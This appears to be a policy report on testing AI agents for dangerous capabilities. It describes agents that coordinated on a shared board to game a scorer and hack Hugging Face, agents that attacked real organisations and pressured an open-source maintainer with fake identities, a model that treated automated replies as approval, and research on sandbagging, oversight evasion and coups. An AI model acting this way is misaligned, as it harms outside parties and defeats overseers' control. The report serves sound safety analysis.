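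Liu and colleagues found a much larger change when agents learned from their own past actions. They gave 11 models a memory of earlier actions that had earned good feedback, then tested them on new requests. In customer service, the share of unsafe responses rose from at most 10% to at least 90% for ten of the models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test had only 40 cases across four fields and another model judged the answers. But the change is large enough to show that an agent can become less safe over time without contact with other agents.

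Other researchers study collusion more directly. *Colosseum* (2026), for instance, is about auditing it in systems whose agents are supposed to cooperate, where testers have to distinguish collusion from the teamwork people want.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents coordinating without permission happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI intended them to work alone. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full cyber capability.

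The agents mainly responsible ran on an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the detail about their behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They estimate that the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and Sol for the rest.

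On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared system where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Most of these agents also had impossible tasks, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. Instead, they spent days trying to get around it.

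The agents divided this work among themselves. About ten hours after the first message, an agent joined that had the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the newcomer began assigning projects to others, who passed parts of them on. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer. The agents also set up mailboxes, agreed on who owned shared files, and developed ways to veto each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

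The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this search for clues about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found publicly exposed, working login details for the site and shared them. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read private data. After another agent confirmed the method, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours.

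According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day, and made the attack public on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August, at a security conference.

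The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified 97 as hoping to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

### What coordination contributed

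The incident shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without being asked. OpenAI calls it the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation, and expects criminals to use such groups deliberately. One of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

OpenAI trains models to share work with subagents through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvising channels of their own. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, unauthorised communication stayed about equally common throughout, but serious cases rose sharply. Impossible tasks also contributed heavily to the behaviour. The 22% of benchmark tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

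Sharing also made some work possible that a lone agent could not have done. Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, so an agent working alone would have gained nothing from the results, but other agents could use results shared on the board. Some agents recruited volunteers with little budget left and pressured those who hesitated. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is the best evidence so far that groups need their own tests, because testing an agent by itself cannot show whether it would make sacrifices for other agents.

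It is much harder to say how much coordination contributed to the break-in. The incident was not an experiment, so there is no comparison group of agents working separately on the same budget. METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. A single agent made both of the discoveries that made the break-in at Hugging Face possible, and rare discoveries become likely when so many agents are running. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making such a discovery, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one would succeed.

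But that agent had started looking for login details because another agent had asked for them. The hundreds of agents that followed could join so quickly only because that agent shared what it found. Coordination therefore probably contributed more to the attack's speed and size than to finding a way in.

The agents also coordinated badly at times. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another asked everyone to leave some shared work alone, but later found it overwritten. By 13 July, after tens of thousands of messages, the group still had no general way to trick the scorer and was still wrong about how the scorer worked. Adding more copies of a model does not necessarily correct an error that they all make.

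The agents cooperated against their instructions, so this was collusion in the broad sense. But in the cases METR examined, agents that considered altering the record of their actions aimed to mislead the automated scorer, not people. The incident is therefore only weak evidence that agents would conspire against their supervisors, though it shows that they can seriously harm an outside company without such a plan.

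METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover, agreed on the questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read them. METR caught Sol making errors but not lying, and acknowledged that it could not rule out deliberate deception. This illustrates Hammond and colleagues' concern about using one AI to check another.

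### Why few policies set a threshold

No company's safety policy lists collusion as a separate danger. A threshold for it would be hard to write because developers define thresholds for models, but a group's behaviour also depends on how people deploy it. Ten agents may behave differently from a thousand, and the results can also change with each agent's budget, whether the agents have related tasks, and whether they share a system that could carry messages.

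In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board when they had more room to reason. In a new evaluation based on ExploitGym, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Whether a model crosses a threshold might therefore depend on its setup.

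There is also no agreed measure of coordination. Counting messages or participants would not work, since a group can exchange 70,000 messages and still not achieve its main goal. A better measure might be the number of separate agents that would have the same chance of success as the group. In the one-step example above, 100 agents that share results are worth 100 separate ones. In the four-step example, it would take about 13,600 separate agents to reach a 74% chance, so each agent that shares results is worth about 136 separate ones. This figure would vary from task to task, but it would distinguish the benefit of coordination from the benefit of extra attempts.

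The first view is largely right about capability. If a group of agents can break into well-defended systems, a threshold for cyber offence should apply however many agents it takes. But this works only if testers include groups in their cyber tests. A model that is below the threshold alone might exceed it when a thousand copies work together, and a developer that tested only one copy would not find out.

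Collusion is not specific to any one domain. It is mostly a matter of propensity, as Shevlane and colleagues classified it in 2023. METR has proposed that investigators ask after an incident whether different copies of a model colluded (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*), but the harm may already have happened by then.

Developers could test for coordination earlier by giving agents separate tasks, telling them to work alone, and leaving them a harmless channel for exchanging messages. They would record how many agents used the channel, ignored it or reported it. Some of the tasks should be impossible, since the agents that looked for help in July were usually those with impossible tasks. Even without an agreed threshold, the results would help a developer decide whether to trust one copy of a model to check another's work.

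## Where do weapons help, self-replication and evading oversight fit?

Besides cyber offence, AI research, manipulation and coordination, testers also have to make time for three other concerns: help with chemical and biological weapons, agents that copy themselves, and models that evade oversight. Giving an agent a task and recording the result works less well for these, because a person usually does the dangerous part of weapons work, self-replication harms nobody until the copies do something else, and a model that is good at evading oversight may hide that ability.

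### Help with weapons

Almost every company safety policy covers chemical or biological weapons. The usual threat is an AI that advises a person in a laboratory, so tests mainly measure uplift, or how much the AI helps that person. OpenAI also tests some tasks an agent would do by itself, such as ordering materials online. But a model could do well on such tests and still be little help to someone who has never used laboratory equipment.

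*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Righetti, who had imagined a similar trial in 2024, is one of its senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of this sort of laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on producing a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

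On the study's main measure, five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI. The researchers had expected far more successes, as had the experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
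| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. When the researchers combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the AI group than the comparison group reached 21 of them. The AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

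Even so, the models helped much less than their scores on written biology tests would suggest. This may be because they often gave wrong answers, which a novice may not recognise, or because laboratory work depends on manual skills that are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

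The trial's implications for newer models depend on which of these reasons mattered more. If wrong answers were the main obstacle, a more accurate model could provide much more uplift. If the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill, improving the written advice would make less difference. The trial cannot separate the two, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models make fewer mistakes on some laboratory problems, and people are getting better at using them.

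The conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, but they worked only four hours a day and could not study at home. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make this work easy for novices, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried. It also shows that a few novices can complete the core tasks without AI if someone provides the laboratory.

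Uplift will become a less useful measure if models can run laboratory equipment themselves, because the person's manual skill would no longer be the bottleneck. Testers would then need to measure what the agent could do alone. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology already covers this possibility.

### Agents that copy themselves

In the usual threat model for self-replication, an agent outside anyone's control obtains money or computing power and installs copies of itself on other machines, and those copies do the same. If they spread across enough machines, switching one off would not stop the rest, which could continue with fraud, hacking or whatever else they were doing.

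Self-replication was one of the first dangerous capabilities tested in agents. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals called it "autonomous replication and adaptation", because an agent would also have to cope with unfamiliar problems. They built four simple agents and gave them 12 relevant tasks. The agents completed only the easiest ones.

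Despite these low scores, Kinniment and colleagues did not rule out self-replication by the next generation of models. They thought further training of the existing models could produce much more capable agents, even if nobody was aiming for self-replication. They also wanted larger models to be tested at intermediate points during training.

In a 2024 analysis of what it called "rogue replication", METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents multiplying to a large scale. AISI tested models on simplified versions of the tasks that self-replication requires, and their success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

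An agent's chance of replicating can be much lower than its 60% success rate on the components. If replication took five steps and the agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. It could improve its chances by retrying some steps, but a failed attempt to buy computing power might alert the seller.

An agent that can copy itself may still be unable to sustain a growing population. If, for example, each copy creates an average of 1.1 new copies before someone shuts it down, a thousand copies would become about 6,700 after 20 generations. With an average of 0.9, only about 120 would be left. A small change in how quickly companies detect and remove the agents could therefore decide whether they spread or die out. To measure whether a population would grow, testers would have to run a simulation in which other people or agents try to stop it, and record how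 much the agents earn, what they spend on computing power and how long they survive.

To replicate, an agent running on a closed model would first need to get its own weights out of the developer's systems, which depends partly on cyber skill. Anyone can start an agent on an open-weight model, so a developer that releases weights cannot rely on its own security to prevent replication.

### Why OpenAI studies replication but does not track it

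OpenAI used to track a broad category called Model Autonomy, which it split into three parts in April 2025. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it.

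OpenAI said the threat models for the two research categories were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. It also already had separate tests for self-improvement. According to Fortune (2025), several experts praised the new framework for paying more attention to replication. But the change weakened OpenAI's commitment in one respect, because the company had previously tracked replication as part of a broader category.

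OpenAI's definition makes it difficult for replication to qualify, because the agents would have to cause severe harm through illegal activity without using any capability from the tracked categories. If they broke into servers to run more copies, for instance, OpenAI would treat this as a cybersecurity risk. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but many of the most plausible paths to severe harm involve hacking, and the remaining ones may never seem serious enough to track.

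AISI's results weaken the case for waiting, since testers can now measure at least some of the components of replication. They don't show how the copies would cause harm on the scale OpenAI requires without hacking or biological weapons, which is the larger gap in OpenAI's reasoning. A sensible compromise would be to measure replication regularly and treat high scores as a reason for stricter safeguards in the tracked categories, because a cyberattack is harder to end if the agent responsible can keep moving to new machines.

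### Evading oversight

Scheming means a model hides its real aims from the people responsible for it. Situational awareness could help it do so by letting it recognise when it is being tested, and sandbagging could make it seem less capable than it is. These abilities matter even when they cause no harm directly, because they could let a model cause other kinds of harm unnoticed and they make test results less reliable.

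Low scores on tests of concealment are less reassuring than low scores in other areas, because the model may be unable to conceal anything or may be hiding its ability to do so.

High scores can mislead too. In *Landmark new METR report*, 80,000 Hours quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Cheating for a better score is different from scheming, but both are reasons to check what an agent did as well as how it scored.

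OpenAI has a research category called Undermining Safeguards, which covers a model deceiving its overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it and gradually sabotaging protections. The category has no threshold, but if a model is rated High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI says its case for the safeguards should hold up against any ability or tendency to undermine them that it has found. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI also calls for a report on safeguards against a misaligned model when a model has either rating in a tracked category. OpenAI's models received such ratings for cyber in 2026, first High and then, with Astra, Critical.

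It makes sense to link these categories because the danger comes from combining them. A model that deceives its supervisors but can do little else is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while the ability to break into protected systems is much more dangerous in a model that can also evade monitoring. OpenAI mentions this risk in its High threshold for cybersecurity: a model that could get around the company's technical controls could also stop it from tracking and reducing other risks.

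The arrangement still depends on OpenAI noticing the problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the new categories but warns that a model could undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to detect. One response is to test the monitoring too, and OpenAI now measures "monitorability", or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This shows whether the company would be likely to notice a model using a hidden ability, though it does not reveal every such ability.

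Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

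Developers also use written arguments instead of a single score. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". It gave METR an unredacted draft, and METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such a report can combine evidence about what a model can do, how it behaves and what would catch sabotage. But it relies more on judgement than a test score does, so readers need reviewers who can see the underlying evidence.

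OpenAI started a broader form of outside review in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will work in a secure environment at the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and monitoring. This could reveal problems that a short test before release would miss, but it is too early to judge the results.

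### Testing a harm, a component or a general skill

Testers can try to measure an entire harmful act, one component of it, or a general skill that many harmful acts require.

| What testers measure | Example | When it is most useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole act, with a harmless substitute | Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | When easier tests can no longer rule the danger out | Slow, expensive and sometimes impossible to do safely |
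| A component | AISI's self-replication tasks | When the harm cannot happen without that component | A high score leaves the other components untested |
| A general skill | METR's time horizons | When testers want early warning about several dangers | A high score does not show which harm is possible |

A test of the whole act comes closest to answering the question, but its result can be out of date by the time it is published. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the laboratory trial was still running, and the researchers published their results six months after the trial ended. A developer that releases several models a year could not run such a trial on each one. It could run one occasionally to check its cheaper tests, as OpenAI's deep dives are meant to do. But the gap that the 2025 trial found between performance on written tests and in the laboratory may change with the next model.

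Component tests work best on bottlenecks, provided that testers also look for ways around them. A low score on earning money would not rule out self-replication, for example, because the agent might still steal computing power. If there are several routes, the agent has to fail on all of them before testers can rule out the capability on those grounds.

Testing general skills is useful when a threat model is too uncertain to divide into steps. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a single programme that combines its work on autonomy and AI research. METR wants to find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and to understand how benchmark scores relate to what models can do in the real world. Using AI research as a proxy for other kinds of research follows similar reasoning.

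Developers can use general tests to decide when to start more specific ones. OpenAI's proposal for thresholds based on perplexity partly works this way. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that perplexity would determine when a model reaches the first threshold, while the criteria for going further would focus on whether people can still monitor it.

### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no separate category for this danger. In *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to try, and warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

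A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. Those capabilities include weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence at a level above the best human experts.

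This threat meets several of the usual selection criteria. The path to harm is plausible, and a coup could be almost impossible to reverse if the new government no longer needed people's cooperation to stay in power. A handful of people taking over without broad support would arguably be new, although coups long predate AI. The threat less clearly meets Karnofsky's criterion of arriving relatively soon, because Forethought concentrates on systems that surpass top experts, while he mostly considered things that some experts can already do.

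OpenAI judges severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, which makes political harms hard to assess. A coup that led to a civil war would easily qualify as severe, but a bloodless one might not, even if millions of people permanently lost their political rights. This is a weakness in the definition, which was designed for harms that are easier to count.

The proposal does worst on measurability. Testers can measure cyber offence and perhaps some kinds of planning, but a coup also depends on who controls the models and whom the models obey. If two companies had equally capable models but only one let its chief executive use them without supervision, the companies could pose very different risks, and tests of the models alone would not reveal the difference.

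An if-then commitment would also be a weak safeguard, because the people who enforce it could be the ones attempting the coup. Outside assessors would have to look for secret loyalties and check who can change a model's instructions, who can use it without monitoring, and whether any one person can override the controls. These checks would be worth doing before a model reached any particular capability level.

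OpenAI's leadership takes the danger of concentrated power seriously, at least in public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that power concentrating in a single person or company was one of two ways AI could go very badly, according to the Free Press Journal. A capability threshold for coups would do little about this, but OpenAI could authorise its new outside assessors to investigate who controls its most capable models, including what access its own executives have.

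## What do the tests miss because of how the domains were chosen?

A developer's claim that a model is safe to release usually depends on several decisions. Testers choose a domain, describe a threat within it, find the bottleneck that stops most people from carrying out the threat, and build a task around that bottleneck. They then score the model and compare the score with a threshold to judge whether the model is safe. Each decision leaves something out, so the claim may cover much less than it appears to.

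### From a domain to a safety claim

AISI's Zero Energy test is a useful example because its design is public. Agents started without a login on a machine connected to a simulated company network. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account for the company's research systems, according to Help Net Security. Mathur reports that AISI gave them no internet access during the test.

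The last two rows of the table assume that a developer uses the result to judge whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold.

| Link in the chain | Decision | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Cyber offence | Deceiving the company's staff |
| Threat model | An intruder takes control of one company's research systems | Attacks on software that many companies use |
| Bottleneck | Finding a route through a well-secured network | Getting in from outside and avoiding human defenders |
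| Task | Recover one administrator's password | Finding valuable files, copying them and staying hidden |
| Score | Share of runs that recover the password | Anything else the agent did along the way |
| Threshold | A novel attack on hardened targets, given only a goal | Simpler attacks on weaker targets |
| Safety claim | A model that fails has not reached this level | Harm that the model could do below this level or by another route |

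Most of these decisions have good reasons. A program can check a password automatically, and an agent without internet access cannot attack outsiders. But the result doesn't measure an agent's ability to carry out cyberattacks in general.

Failing against a hardened network does not show that a model would fail against an easier target. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but it was also one of the two models whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents found a different weakness in Hugging Face's systems, where someone had left working login details exposed.

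The number of attempts also limits the claim. If Sol had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, because a model with that rate would fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Dangers that common benchmarks leave out

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well popular benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities and nine propensities that the EU Code of Practice lists for developers to consider. They chose five benchmarks that appear in leading developers' published documents and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. Together, the six contain 194,955 questions.

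An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. To check the labels, experts classified a sample of 597 questions. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in each benchmark concerned a tendency to invent facts, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could count in more than one category. Very few questions tested the capabilities on most companies' lists.

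| Capability or propensity in the Code | Questions in the six benchmarks | Examples of tests elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and deception | 642 | Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations with volunteers |
| Cyber offence | 31 | Cybench and simulated networks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial |
| Autonomy | 5 | METR's time horizons |
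| AI research | 0 | RE-Bench and PaperBench |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 | ARC Evals' tasks from 2023 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | OpenAI's measurements of monitorability |
| Collusion between AI systems | 0 | *Colosseum* |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions under the Code's four main risks. They counted 88.2% of the questions as relevant to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to weapons, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because it includes questions about invented facts and social bias. Only about 0.3% of the questions tested manipulation or deception directly. A developer could therefore run many of the questions counted under manipulation without learning whether its model can manipulate anyone.

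The choice of benchmarks largely determined the result. Most of the six benchmarks measure general knowledge, reasoning or bias, and were not designed to detect dangerous capabilities. Several of the specialised tests in the table already existed. The researchers acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests, often confidentially, and argue that these do little for public accountability. That is a fair point about confidential tests, but it does not explain why the researchers left out Cybench and RE-Bench, which are public.

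The study is therefore good evidence that a developer cannot assess severe risks with general benchmarks, but weak evidence that nobody tests for those risks. AISI had released RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication, a few months before the study. It expanded its coverage in 2026 with SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the isolated environments that contain them, and with tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

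These tests are not yet a common standard. Different organisations run them on different models, and no single set covers the whole Code. A regulator would struggle to compare two developers if one reported a RepliBench score and the other reported only that its staff had considered self-replication.

### Tests that omit the hardest step

A test can cover the right domain but have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the real-world ability it is meant to measure. A common cause is a task that resembles the harm but leaves out the step that is hardest in practice.

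Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model has a 95% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 10% chance of avoiding the security team in the fifth. The model would score 81% on a test of the first four steps, but would have only an 8% chance of completing the whole attack. If a new version had a 90% chance of avoiding the security team, its chance of completing the attack would rise to 73%, but its test score would still be 81%.

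| | Test of the first four steps | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 10% chance at the fifth step | 81% | 8% |
| New model, 90% chance at the fifth step | 81% | 73% |

Zero Energy has a gap of this kind because it had no security team. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the NCSC's warning that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the gap was between answering written biology questions and doing laboratory work. For mass persuasion, it is between changing a paid volunteer's mind and getting a voter to join the conversation.

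Testers can underestimate a model by limiting how much computing power it can use, as most tests do. AISI found that raising the limit changed both the difficulty of the tasks agents could complete and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A developer that keeps the limit low to save money might conclude that a model is below a threshold when a patient attacker using more computing power could get it to do much more.

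Cheating can also make scores too high, and AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the model found a clever attack or a mistake in the test.

Making a test more realistic can solve some of these problems, but it can also make the test more dangerous. Real attackers use the internet and deceive people, so a test that allows neither leaves out an important part of an attack. But an agent with internet access can use it against real people, as some of AISI's agents did in July 2026.

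### What agents do outside their task

Most capability tests score an agent on whether it completes its task, so they can miss harmful things it does along the way. In a capture-the-flag test, an agent that returns the correct flag passes even if it broke into an unrelated company to get it.

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations across six runs. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected.

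The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic discovered them. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a test built around hardened networks would not have shown whether they could break in this way.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company but continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. These differences matter greatly for safety, but a score based on finding the flag would not show them. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled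 comparison of the models.

AISI found more of this behaviour in a much smaller set of runs. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

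AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack, but did not specify what internet use was allowed. In some runs, faulty instructions also led an agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so the faulty instructions cannot fully explain it.

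In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 led to a breach, while in AISI's tests about one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action. These rates are not directly comparable, because the organisations counted different things and the agents had different access to the internet. But the number of runs clearly matters, since a test with 100 runs would have only about a 0.4% chance of revealing something that happens once in 23,500 runs.

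AISI later tested for this behaviour deliberately, in a simulation with no connection to real systems. The test focused on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

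Astra often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Such requests would be a weak safeguard in an office where staff approve dozens a day without reading them closely, though a developer could see them as a sign of caution.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In them, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions while browsing or doing office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

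These results may be compatible, since a model could respect limits in ordinary work but ignore them when a difficult hacking task gives it a reason to. AISI's percentages also count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as inclination. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because AISI found that Astra carried out other unsanctioned activities more often than the older models. A developer that ran only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

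### Harms that combine several capabilities

The attack on the open-source project in July combined a cyberattack with attempted manipulation, and it also involved cooperation between agents. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and giving instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI found that later agents used them.

Separate tests of cyber offence and manipulation would probably have missed the danger. A standard cyber range contains no software maintainer to deceive, and a standard persuasion study has volunteers discuss public policy. A model could get unremarkable scores on both and still get malicious code into a popular program, because careful reviewers may be easier to deceive than well-written software is to break into.

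Capabilities can also give an attacker alternative routes to the same goal. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if its model had at least a 50% chance of getting into a company's network. The model has a 30% chance of getting in through a software flaw and a 30% chance of persuading an employee to let it in. Neither figure reaches the threshold, but if the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

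Dividing the tests into domains can hide this even from a careful developer. The cyber and manipulation teams may each report 30%, with nobody responsible for the combined figure. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by treating self-replication that relies on hacking as a cybersecurity risk, but this works only if the cyber tests include replication.

Testing every combination would be impractical. The nine capabilities in Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 table form 36 pairs. At Open Philanthropy's figure of $0.2 million to $5 million per project, one test for each pair would cost between $7.2 million and $180 million in total, and testing groups of three would add to that.

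It takes less work to start from a harm and test together whatever capabilities it requires. AISI has used this approach to measure how models can assist with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Its later simulation of supply-chain attacks also included deception, with fake accounts that argued against accurate security reviews. However, testers cannot tell from a low score on a combined test which capability was missing, so they still need separate tests to predict how close the next model will come to causing the harm.

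### How funders influence coverage

Some domains have tests partly because a funder offered to pay for them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, first invited proposals for tests of LLM agents in November 2023. Coefficient Giving says it had awarded $25 million by the time that call closed in July 2024. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, *Request for Proposals*, lists relevance to global catastrophic risk first among the criteria that new benchmarks must meet. The funder wanted to cover areas including cyber offence and AI research.

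A grant for one set of tests can affect how both governments and developers judge models. Open Philanthropy helped to fund Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles. American and British government institutes used it in late 2024 to test new models before release, and Anthropic says that it began its own cybersecurity evaluations with Cybench in February 2025.

Sharing a benchmark makes results easier to compare and saves each organisation from building its own, but every organisation that relies on it misses whatever it leaves out. Cybench, for example, has no employees to deceive and no security team to avoid. An organisation that adopts it because it is ready to use may not go on to build a test that includes them.

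The funder's grants probably had more influence on which tests became common than on which dangers companies named, though it is hard to say how much they changed the list of priorities. AI companies were already worried about cyber offence and might have paid for similar tests themselves. But companies would have had less reason to publish the tests, and public benchmarks have let outsiders check developers' claims.

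Other funders could balance this influence, but they have often spent less. In 2024, AISI offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic AI safety", meaning how AI affects the wider systems in which people use it. It announced 20 recipients the following year, so the grants totalled at most £4 million. AISI has also run its own studies of how chatbots affect voters.

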